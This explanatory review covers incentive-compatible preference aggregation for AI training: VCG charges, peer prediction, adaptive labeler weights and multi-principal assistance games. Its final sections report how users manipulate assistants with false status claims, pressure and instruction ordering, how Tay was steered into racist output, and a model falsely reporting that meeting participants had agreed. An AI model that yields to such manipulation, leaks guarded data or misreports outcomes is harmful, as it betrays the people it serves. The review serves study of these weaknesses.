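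The provider has little freedom to choose a different charge. For common penalties, including the usual one, any other charge that stops groups from gaining by misreporting can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The proof is harder when group sizes are whole numbers, because a report can't change gradually from one size to the next. Sun and colleagues get round this with a group that likes all responses equally. Its size has no effect on training, so the proof can use it to connect different sizes.

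A provider therefore can't cap the charges, or give a discount to groups that report modest demands, without bringing back a reason to lie. If groups have no reason to lie and the provider never pays money out, its charge can't be lower than the paper's in any situation. And if honest groups must never pay more than they gain, in some situations the charge can't be noticeably higher than the paper's.

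The formula also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the least satisfied group. For such rules, a suitable charge exists only if the rule satisfies a condition called cycle monotonicity. Roughly, this means that if several preferences a group might have are each paired with the model they would lead to, reassigning those models among the preferences never increases the total value. Sun and colleagues describe this condition as complex to check.

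### Simulated lies on Llama-2

To see whether lying would benefit groups with real language models, Sun and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, an assistant served a group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. In the second, a model summarised Reddit posts for a group that valued faithfulness to the original and another that valued the summary's general quality. They gave the two groups sizes of 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

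One group then tried two kinds of lie while the other stayed honest. The simpler lie multiplied the group's size by a number $\alpha$. The other reported a polarised reward model,

$$\beta \times \text{own rewards} + (1-\beta) \times \text{the other group's rewards}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures the polarisation, and a value of 1 means the group reports honestly. With a $\beta$ of 1.5, a group that values harmlessness reports 1.5 times its own reward for each response, minus half the reward for humour. It pretends to dislike jokes, although it doesn't mind them. Unlike exaggerating the group's size, this lie requires some knowledge of what the other group wants.

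Both lies made the trained model more valuable to the group, but they also increased the group's charge. Once the charge was subtracted, the group was best off reporting honestly in every case.

The effect is easiest to see in an additional simulation with three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. Only the first group lied about its size:

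| Members claimed | Value to the group | Charge | Value minus charge | Total value to all three groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

In the last row, the group gets everything it wants and the other two groups get nothing. Its charge of 6.51 is what they could have had without it.

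Claiming six members changed nothing because the provider was choosing from a short list of models. Finding the best possible model for every set of reports would have taken far too much training, so Sun and colleagues trained one model on each reward model, blended their parameters in different proportions, and picked the best blend. A small lie often leads to the same blend. When every possible model is available, even a small lie shifts the result, but the group loses very little by it. In a separate simulation without language models, a group lied by moving some reward from its least favourite outcome to its favourite. Without a charge, doubling a very small lie nearly doubled the group's gain. With the charge, the group lost almost nothing from such a lie, and doubling the lie roughly quadrupled the loss.

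These experiments are better evidence of how much a group can gain by lying than of whether the charge works. The researchers wrote the lies themselves and tried only a few kinds. The theorem already guarantees that no lie can beat honesty when the list of blends is fixed, the values are exact and the other groups are honest. A real provider would have to build its blends from the reported reward models, which could be false. A group could then influence which models are on the list as well as which one wins, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

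### Training the models that nobody uses

To calculate the charges, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without each group. This requires one additional training run per group, so a model for five departments takes six runs. The provider uses five of the resulting models only to calculate the charges.

Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. In the first, the provider uses whichever copy of the model saved during the main run would have suited the other groups best. This requires no extra training and never produces a negative charge. But a group's own report affects which copies exist, so the group might be able to lower its charge by lying. Sun and colleagues expect this to be too complicated to exploit in practice, the same kind of protection that the normalized median had in Karlsruhe.

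The second shortcut is to train a separate model without each group but stop the training early. The group can't influence that model, so it still can't gain by misreporting. However, the half-trained model may suit the other groups less well than the finished one. If so, the charge is negative and the provider has to pay the group.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) offers a third possibility. It studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, one data source at a time. If each stage finds its exact optimum, the sources' effects on the relative probability of two responses multiply. The provider can then use one model per source to work out what any combination of sources would have produced.

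The two-group example works the same way. Training on group 1 alone multiplies the odds of X against Y by 2.23, and training on group 2 alone multiplies them by 0.30. Training on both multiplies them by 0.67, the product of the two.

Training on each group's data separately takes about as many runs as leaving out each group in turn, but each run is much shorter. If five groups supply equal amounts of data, each of the five runs uses one fifth of the data instead of four fifths. Tamine and colleagues use the method to divide credit between data sources, rather than to charge for influence. Since real training never finds the exact optimum, charges that a provider reconstructed this way would contain errors, and groups might learn to exploit them.

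### Charges from imperfect reports

Even an honest group's reward model won't capture its preferences perfectly, and the provider also makes errors when it estimates values from a sample of responses. Sun and colleagues show that if the reward model the provider uses differs from the reported one by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, a group of $w_i$ members can expect to gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying about its rewards. For a group of 100 people and an error of 0.02, the maximum expected gain is 4, compared with the 100 the group would get from a model that always gave its favourite response. If working out a profitable lie takes more effort than that gain is worth, the group might as well be honest. But the bound depends on the largest error on any response, and reward models can be badly wrong about unusual responses.

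Groups may also be unable to state a reward for every response. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) compute VCG payments from simple comparisons in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. In their main application, an electricity grid operator needs households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. Few people could put a price on this, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The operator estimates each household's costs from its answers, chooses the cheapest plan, and pays the households, because here they bear the costs.

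If the operator asks enough well-chosen questions, a household can gain no more by lying than the error in its estimated costs, except with a small probability that the operator sets in advance. Asking four times as many questions halves the bound on this error. Imperfect estimates also weaken the other guarantees, so an honest household can lose a little by taking part.

Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows how consistently each household answers. This is a strong assumption, because if a household is twice as consistent as the operator thinks, its estimated costs will be about twice as high as they should be.

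### Teams that lie together

VCG prevents a single team from gaining by lying, but two teams can gain by lying together. Suppose Fast is worth 10 to team 1 and Careful is worth a total of 7 to teams 2 and 3, so Fast should win. If teams 2 and 3 each claim that Careful is worth 11 to them, Careful wins by 22 to 10. It would still win by 11 to 10 with only one of their claims, so neither team is pivotal and neither pays anything. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement, so it doesn't need enforcing.

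*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) lists this kind of collusion among the weaknesses of VCG auctions, along with a variant in which one bidder uses several identities. A single department that values Careful at 7 could register as two teams and make the same two claims. Sun and colleagues' charge protects against a group that exaggerates its size, but not against one that registers twice.

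A company knows how many departments it has, so it should worry less about false identities than a provider that sells to the public does. It should worry more about collusion, since its departments talk to each other every day.

### Who can afford to be honest

The proofs assume that every group can pay its charge. In the original example, Careful wins, and team 3 owes 2 whenever that happens, even if it claims a little less. If team 3 has only 1 to spend, it has to claim less than 2 and let Fast win, although Careful is worth more to the three teams together.

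In Sun and colleagues' model, members of different groups count equally because their reward models share a scale, but this works as intended only if a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If the members of one group would each pay ten times as much as others for the same improvement, the group's best strategy is to claim ten times its true size, because the result is worth the higher charge to them. The reported size would then measure willingness to pay instead of the number of people.

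*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the token auction, in which each participant's own language model proposes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), and the participant bids money for influence. The auction blends the proposals and charges participants for their influence. For example, if two participants want different words and both bid 1, each pays about 0.19 when each word's probability equals its participant's share of the bids. Participants can't gain by misstating their bids as long as a higher bid always brings the blend closer to the bidder's proposal. Sun and colleagues point out that this work doesn't deal with participants who misreport what they want the text to contain.

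Inside one organisation, a charge affects a department only if the department could have spent the money on something else. If head office covers any overspending at the end of the year, the manager who answers the questions can exaggerate for free. Tokens that can be spent only on influencing the assistant have a similar weakness, because departments have no reason to save them.

The organisation also has to decide what to do with the money. Returning each team's payment would cancel the charge. In the original example, sharing the total equally gives team 1 a reason to lie. If team 1 reports honestly, teams 2 and 3 pay a total of 3, and team 1's share is 1. If it claims 6.9 instead of 5, Careful still wins, but the other two pay a total of 6.8 and team 1's share rises to about 2.27.

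Sun and colleagues suggest that the groups share the cost of training, so the charges could go towards that. But they may not cover it. If all three teams wanted Careful, no team would be pivotal, so none would pay anything. The organisation could add a fixed fee without changing the incentive to report honestly, although some groups might then pay more than the model is worth to them.

The charges may also seem unfair. A department that handles patient complaints and needs unusually careful answers would pay every time its needs changed the result, while departments with typical needs would often pay nothing. An organisation that wants to hear about such needs may be reluctant to charge for them, and could instead reward people based on how their reported needs compare with other people's.

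## Scoring reporters against one another

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports that nobody can check. It rewards each person according to how their report relates to other people's.

### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction treats one person's honest report as evidence about another's. If one labeler finds a response good, a second labeler who reads it will probably find it good too. In the original method, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, the organisation converts each person's report into a forecast of somebody else's report. It then pays the person for the forecast's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. Honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, but there can be others. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to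 choose the scoring rule so that people earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a simpler kind of payment, which rewards agreement on the same task and penalizes agreement across different tasks. Suppose two labelers mark many responses as good or bad. When they are honest, both call a response good 50 per cent of the time, both call it bad 30 per cent of the time, and they disagree on the other 20 per cent. Each labeler earns a point for matching the other's label on the same response and loses a point for matching the other's label on a different response.

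| What the labelers do | Matches on the same response | Matches on different responses | Expected points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "good" to the longer half of responses | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Without the subtraction, labelers would earn more by always saying "good" than by being honest. But the last row shows that they can earn even more by judging length alone. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when people have other information they could coordinate on, no peer-prediction mechanism makes honesty the best equilibrium for everyone in every setting. It finds that simply checking some reports against the truth works better. Such checks help with factual errors in a response, but not with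 an operator's priorities.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Each answer earns

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right),$$

where the average is a geometric mean. People therefore score well by giving an answer that is more common than the group expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

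The method works because people's own preferences tell them something about other people's. Suppose a large group of operators must say whether they prefer brief or thorough answers. Before considering their own preferences, they all think that the share who prefer brief answers is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent. An operator who prefers brief answers should then consider 30 per cent three times as likely as 10, and so predict 25 per cent on average. An operator who prefers thorough answers should predict about 19 per cent. If everyone else is honest, the scores are as follows:

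| | Score for reporting "brief" | Score for reporting "thorough" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If 10% prefer brief answers | −0.66 | 0.11 |
| If 30% prefer brief answers | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Average expected by someone who prefers brief answers | **0.12** | −0.07 |
| Average expected by someone who prefers thorough answers | −0.20 | **0.01** |

Both kinds of operator expect to do best by being honest, even though those who prefer brief answers know they are in the minority. This doesn't make the method strategyproof, because the calculation assumes everyone else is honest.

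The method also requires shared beliefs about how preferences arise. *Collective Revelation* explains that it can work even for questions such as whether someone prefers red or white wine. The usual proof treats each person's preference as an independent random draw and assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Departments in one company may not fit this description, because a legal department that knows its needs are unusual learns nothing from them about what the marketing department wants. If everyone in a large group already knows how many people hold each view, the predictions match the true shares and every answer scores zero.

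*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these items, and paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method can discourage casual overclaiming. But participants had no reason to care how the researchers used their answers, whereas an operator has reason to care how an AI system uses the priorities they state.

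### Effort and honesty together

Labelers may also give poor answers to save effort. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a model of pairwise comparisons in which an annotator's strategy includes both effort and truthfulness. The model mirrors the assumptions that developers make when they fit reward models for RLHF. It comes with three properties that a good payment scheme should have:

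- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** In an uninformed equilibrium, annotators' answers don't depend on what they are judging. The name suggests that a scheme should rule such equilibria out.
- **ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility.** Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility normally means that people expect to do best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The ω marks the paper's own version of this condition.
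- **Effort Competitiveness.** This presumably requires that careful work pays well enough to compete with careless work.

The payment in the first example does not seem to have the first property. If one labeler always says "good", the other expects a payment of zero whatever they do, so it is an equilibrium for both to always say "good", even though both would earn more if both were honest.

Manyika and colleagues propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three properties. Their paper therefore leaves open whether any payment scheme does. They say they are concerned about low-effort or dishonest feedback, but a scheme that solves this problem might still not deter an annotator who cares which response wins.

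### Taking influence away from inaccurate labelers

An organisation can also reward accurate reporters with influence instead of money. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes a system that reduces the influence of labelers whose reports turn out inaccurate. The system compares reports with what customers later prefer, so unlike peer prediction, it needs an outside check.

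Every labeler starts with a weight of 1. In each round, labeler $i$ looks at $m$ pairs of responses and reports $r_{ij}$, the probability that the first response in pair $j$ is better. The system trains the language model on the weighted average of these reports. It then observes $p_j$, which is 1 if customers prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second, and updates each weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_{ij}-p_j)^2\right).$$

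The number $\alpha$ determines how quickly inaccurate labelers lose weight. If a labeler believes the probability is $q$ but reports $r$, the expected squared error is

$$(r-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $r = q$. For example, a labeler who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 from an honest report and 0.40 from a report of 1. Labelers who want the highest expected weight should therefore be honest.

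Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lies. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a rule that gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for a larger error. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more. The paper also shows that Hedge, a standard learning method that shrinks weights exponentially, rewards exaggeration. Methods that infer the truth from the reports reward siding with the majority.

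Hao and Duan's guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the system's total squared error and that of the best single labeler. With $N$ labelers, $T$ rounds and a suitable $\alpha$, regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

Average regret per round therefore approaches zero, but slowly. With five labelers, the bound is about 0.27 per round after 100 rounds. This is no better than ignoring all the labelers and always reporting 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. After 500 rounds, or almost ten years of weekly updates, the bound is about 0.12.

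The method did better than this in simulations. In the 2026 paper, the most accurate of five simulated workers had over 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the system could consult only one worker per round, the best worker's share reached nearly 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds. But the best worker was easy to identify, because its reports were within 0.1 of the truth while the next best worker's were off by about 0.5.

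Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2 to predict whether radio channels were busy, using recorded wireless signals. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Their method had the highest win rate of those tested, meaning the share of test questions that the trained model got right and the original model got wrong. This measure doesn't subtract the questions that the original model got right and the trained model got wrong. The workers' beliefs came from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to the incentives.

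### When the outcome matters more than the score

Scores discourage lying only if operators care more about the score than about what they could gain by lying. Suppose a department in the first example could gain €2,800 by reversing its labels on 100 responses. Its expected score would fall from 28 points to −28, so each point would have to be worth at least €50 to deter it. If all five departments labelled honestly, the company would pay them a total of €7,000 at €50 a point to prevent a lie worth €2,800.

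The company would also have to know how much the department could gain. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* notes that an organisation can scale up payments to cover the cost of effort if it knows the maximum cost. But if the company set payments by asking departments how much they stood to gain, the departments would have a reason to exaggerate that too. Charges for influence avoid this problem because they depend on how much the other departments lose from the lie.

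People may also care about more than their average score. If a company gives a fixed bonus to everyone above some threshold, a risky lie may offer a better chance of the bonus than honesty does. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang and Pennock (2025) look for payments under which, whatever the threshold, honesty gives at least as good a chance of exceeding it as any other strategy. They find that no existing peer-prediction mechanism naturally achieves this without strong assumptions. Converting scores into chances of winning a fixed prize achieves it, but often makes the payments less sensitive to the quality of the reports. Their own mechanism works for reports with two possible values. These guarantees assume that people care only about their scores, but people may also want to influence what the AI system does.

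Hao and Duan's proof has the same gap. Their 2024 paper begins with labelers who want to pull the system towards their own preferences, but then assumes they simply want as much total weight as possible. This explains its surprising claim that the median rule isn't truthful. In their model, labelers want their report to be the median, even if another report would give the same outcome.

An operator who wants weight in order to use it would behave differently. Suppose there are five labelers with equal weights, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.12. By reporting 1 instead of 0.6 on a single comparison, an operator moves the average by 8 percentage points and expects to lose only about 0.04 per cent of her weight. If she did this on every comparison in every round, she would end up with about 14 per cent of the weight she would have earned by reporting honestly.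 Her best strategy may be to build up weight by answering unimportant questions honestly and to lie about the few that matter. She has no reason to protect her weight in the last round, since there are no later rounds in which to use it.

### Sincere dissent

Suppose four departments always prefer thorough answers and a fifth always prefers brief ones. Each pair they compare has one answer of each kind, in random order, and the company scores them as in the first example. The fifth department never agrees with its peers on the same pair and agrees with them half the time on different pairs, so it loses an average of half a point per comparison. If it pretends to prefer thorough answers, it gains an average of half a point instead, and the reports show no disagreement.

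One reply to this objection is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec argues removes all bias in favour of consensus by comparing answers with predictions. The earlier example shows how a minority can benefit from honesty. But this only helps if the fifth department believes its preference is more common than the others think, and it has little reason to believe that in a company of five departments that know each other well.

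A high score also doesn't make an answer right. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* describes a related method that treats surprisingly common answers as more likely to be true, and suggests that it could be applied even to the morality of abortion. In the example with brief and thorough answers, if 30 per cent of operators preferred brief answers, "brief" would be surprisingly common. A system that followed this method would give everyone brief answers, although 70 per cent wanted thorough ones.

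Adaptive weights can leave a dissenter with almost no influence. Suppose customers prefer the thorough answer 80 per cent of the time. Four operators always report that it is better, and a fifth, who speaks for the other customers, always reports that it is worse. With the same $\alpha$ of 0.12, the fifth operator's weight after 100 rounds is about 1/2,000 of each other operator's. She could keep her weight by predicting what customers will choose instead of reporting her own priorities. If all five operators did this, they would all report 0.8, and the average distance between their reports would fall from 0.4 to 0.

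Hao and Duan largely avoid this problem in their 2026 paper by considering only questions with a correct answer, such as whether a road is congested. They show that the method tolerates some errors in the later check. If the check is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most 0.05. But this result covers only measurement errors, and a department's preference for brief answers isn't one. A company could reasonably use adaptive weights to decide whom to trust about factual mistakes in an assistant's answers, while giving every department a fixed say in what the assistant should prioritise.

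## One assistant serving several people

An assistant can also infer people's priorities from what they do. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a robot serves a person whose goals it doesn't know at the start. If there is only one person, they have every reason to help the robot learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different goals. The robot watches each person do a task, infers what each wants, and then acts for their total benefit. But each person cares only about their own benefit, so they may have a reason to mislead the robot.

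### Exaggerating by example

Each person's demonstration acts as a report, and it is a misreport if the person would have acted differently if no robot were watching. Suppose two people show a warehouse robot how to divide a 40-minute round between packing and tidying. The first packs for 10 minutes, and the second wants the robot to pack for 25. Under feature matching, a common way of learning from demonstrations, the robot looks for goals that would make its behaviour match the average of what it saw. If the second person honestly packs for 25 minutes, the robot will pack for 17.5, but if she packs for all 40, it will pack for the 25 she wants.

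This is the mean rule again, with behaviour in place of stated weights. With $N$ people, person $i$ should aim to demonstrate

$$N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_j,$$

where $\phi_i^*$ is the amount of each activity that she wants from the robot and $\phi_j$ is the amount that person $j$ demonstrated.

She may not be able to perform that demonstration, because it could require 50 minutes of packing in a 40-minute round. She then needs the closest one she can perform. Checking every route would take far too long, since four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about $10^{24}$ routes. Fickinger and colleagues instead describe a plan by how likely it is to include each move from each place at each step, which takes only 4,800 numbers on a grid of 30 squares. The rules of movement become linear equations, and finding the closest plan becomes a least-squares problem. A computer can solve this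 in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A designer therefore can't rely on the calculation being too hard.

The calculation requires her to know what the others demonstrated. It also assumes that the closest match to her ideal is best for her, which may be wrong if she can't reach the ideal and cares more about some activities than others. An earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), more cautiously describes the result as an approximate best response.

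That paper tested the method with two simulated people on a five-by-six grid with three features. The second person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0, and whether she gained by misleading the robot depended on what the first person valued. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second person's honest route was also her best one. When the first person valued only the third feature, which the second person cared nothing about, she did better with a route she would not have taken for her own sake.

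### Demonstrations that cost something

Gibbard's 1978 theorem covers demonstrations as well as votes, so a cleverer way of learning from them won't make honesty safe. Fickinger and colleagues propose changing the demonstrations instead. If people demonstrate while doing real work, a false demonstration means doing that work in a way they like less. Person $i$ then wants to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\text{own work}) + R_i(\text{robot's work}),$$

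where $R_i$ is the reward that she gets from a piece of work and $\beta$ is how much her own work matters to her relative to the robot's.

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$ and $\beta > M$, no one can gain from a false demonstration under any aggregation rule. Suppose that $M$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 11. A person who gives a false demonstration loses at least one point of reward, which counts for at least 11 to her, and the robot's work can't be worth more than 10 to her. The paper defines $M$ as the highest reward for a single step, but over a longer task the robot could earn her that much at every step. The argument holds for longer tasks only if $M$ is the limit for the whole task.

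If rewards can be fractions, the condition becomes $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in reward between any person's best and second-best options. With $M = 10$ and a gap of 0.1, $\beta$ would have to exceed 100. People with two equally good favourites can still choose strategically which one to demonstrate.

These conditions are demanding. In the first example, her own work has to matter more than ten times as much as everything the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues' earlier paper gives a similar condition as a number of rounds, for the case where the robot acts only once and copies the option that most people demonstrated most often. If each person's favourite is worth at most 10 and beats the next option by more than 1, 21 rounds of real work are enough, because misleading the robot would mean doing the wrong thing in about half of them. But most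 organisations want an assistant to work for much longer than people spend training it. If a department demonstrates for one week and the assistant then does similar work for two years, $\beta$ is about 0.01.

In the gridworld, the strategic person became honest when $\beta$ was above 100, and the total benefit to both people rose significantly. The threshold of 100 isn't directly comparable with $M$, because the program that planned her route measured her gain from the robot by a squared distance instead of a reward.

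Fickinger and colleagues use a vote to show that a smaller $\beta$ can still help. Three people choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are settled at random. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for her second choice and the other for her third.

| | Votes for her favourite | Votes for her second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
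| Value of the group's decision to her | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Value of carrying out her own vote | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Total if $\beta = 0$ | 0.33 | **0.40** |
| Total if $\beta = 1$ | **0.83** | 0.80 |

An honest vote leads to a three-way tie, which is worth a third of a point to the voter on average. If her vote affects only the group's decision, she should vote for her second choice. If she first has to carry out whatever she votes for, and cares about that as much as about the group's decision, she should vote honestly.

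Now consider every way of dividing one point of value among the three options. Without consequences, a person might gain by lying whenever her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for 1/3 of these divisions. When $\beta$ is 1, the share falls to 1/9. The same geometry gives a general formula,

$$\frac{1}{3(1 + 2\beta)},$$

so a $\beta$ of 10 would leave about 1.6 per cent. The share never reaches zero, because some people will always be nearly indifferent between their first two choices.

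Even honest demonstrations show only what people like best. Suppose two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. So Fickinger and colleagues propose a second procedure, in which the robot works with each person in turn and gives them an action's reward only the first time they choose it. People therefore choose actions in order of preference, and an action earns 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third. Half the time, the robot ends up choosing at random. Otherwise, it picks an action with probability proportional to its points.

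In the example, the robot would choose the middle action about 30 per cent of the time, for an average total of 0.66. If it could choose only between the two favourites, the total would be 0.6. People would rather have the rewards sooner, which gives them a reason to start with their favourites. But this deters misreporting only if they would lose more from the delay than they could gain by influencing the robot's final choice.

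### When daily work can serve as evidence

This model roughly fits a support team that answers customers itself before an assistant takes over. A team member who wants the assistant to write long replies could exaggerate by writing very long ones, but would then handle fewer tickets and might miss a bonus. Old records are even better if they date from before anyone planned to use them to steer a system, as the Moral Machine answers do.

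However, the assistant can't learn from the team's replies how to weigh the support team's requests against the sales team's. The replies may also reflect a manager's targets. An employee who writes short replies because the company counts tickets may want an assistant to write long ones. $\beta$ can't correct for that, because in the model people judge their own work and the robot's by the same standard.

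The burden of exaggerating also has to fall on the person who does it. The computing users who padded their jobs with infinite loops wasted their employer's machine time, not their own time. Many of the methods people use to guide AI systems, including ratings, rankings and the comparisons used in training, take almost no effort, so $\beta$ is close to zero for these methods.

### Microsoft's Tay

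Fickinger and colleagues discuss one real system, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned to converse from tweets people sent it. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters trained it to mix racist comments into its conversation.

Fickinger and colleagues point out that the people whose messages trained Tay knew they could influence it. Its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment. The users also disagreed with each other, and the pranksters gained influence by sending extreme messages and sending many of them. Fickinger and colleagues compare these messages to the exaggerated demonstrations in their model. They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

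Work accounts would probably have deterred the racist messages, but Tay is a weak example of strategic misreporting because nobody knows how offensive the pranksters really wanted it to be. If they wanted it as offensive as possible, their messages were honest attempts at sabotage rather than exaggerations. Work accounts would also have discouraged people from revealing sincere preferences that their employers disliked. The penalty on a work account grows as a demonstration departs from what the employer allows, whereas in the model it grows as the demonstration departs from what the person really wants.

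### Written instructions from several users

Operators usually tell an assistant what they want in writing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 language models serve several people at once, whom they call users. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three tasks:

- **Following instructions.** Between two and ten users send requests, some of which conflict. Each user has an authority level, and the model has to put the higher level first. For example, a chief executive may want to halt a project that an engineer wants to continue.
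- **Controlling access.** The model guards confidential information, such as salaries, and has a list of the users who may see it. Other users try to obtain it, for instance by claiming to have permission.
- **Scheduling a meeting.** The model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the cases, users reveal some of their constraints only if the model asks.

The table gives the results for some of the models, with 100 as a perfect score. The score in the first column falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

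| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

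Most models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for instance, fell from 94.2 to 86.8. Some models also became worse at keeping secrets as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. In one meeting, Llama 3 70B stated that everyone had agreed on a time that one participant had just rejected.

Keeping track of several people seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Yang and colleagues gave four of the models the same scheduling problems but let a single organiser speak for everyone, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points.

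Yang and colleagues worry that a model without an explicit rule for conflicts may "favor assertive wording, frequent roles, or superficially dominant narratives". If so, operators could gain influence by writing more forcefully or more often, but the experiments don't establish this. The Muses-Bench benchmark gives the model fixed authority levels or a fixed list of authorised users, and Yang and colleagues leave weighing people's preferences to future work. Another language model plays the users in the access and scheduling tasks, and none of the experiments measures whether a user gets more by overstating how much a request matters.

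It does include users who apply pressure or claim urgency, but only to obtain confidential information. These tactics barely changed the scores. That is mildly reassuring, though pressure should be easier to resist when a list determines who is right than when two departments have equally good claims.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of job titles by giving the highest authority to the user with the most junior title and telling the models to go by the stated authority. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. A user who mentions an impressive title might therefore gain influence over some models even when the models are told that titles don't count.

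### Emphasis, order and status

No experiment published up to autumn 2026 appears to have measured whether emphasis, urgency or repetition makes a model favour one user over another of equal standing. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studies something similar by varying how many other AI agents oppose the right answer, how long their arguments are, and whether they appeal to credibility, logic or emotion. But the arguments come from AI agents instead of users, and the questions have correct answers, unlike a dispute over priorities. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studies people allocating money to charities with an AI facilitator, but mentions strategic gaming of such systems only as a risk.

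The evidence that the order of instructions matters is better. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download) pairs of conflicting instructions, such as two ways of naming the same field. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 23 and 63 per cent when they were in separate messages. The instructions came from sources such as a user and a saved note, not from rival users. However, the systems that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate slots for different users, so everybody's requests had to go into one message. If Laddha and colleagues' result carries over, the department at the top of that message has a large advantage, whatever it writes.

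Claims about status can also influence an assistant. Laddha and colleagues cite work by Geng and others, who found that phrases such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than placing an instruction in the system message, which is supposed to outrank a user's. An operator who falsely claims the chief executive's support misstates who wants something, but this could affect the system in the same way as exaggerating how much she wants it herself.

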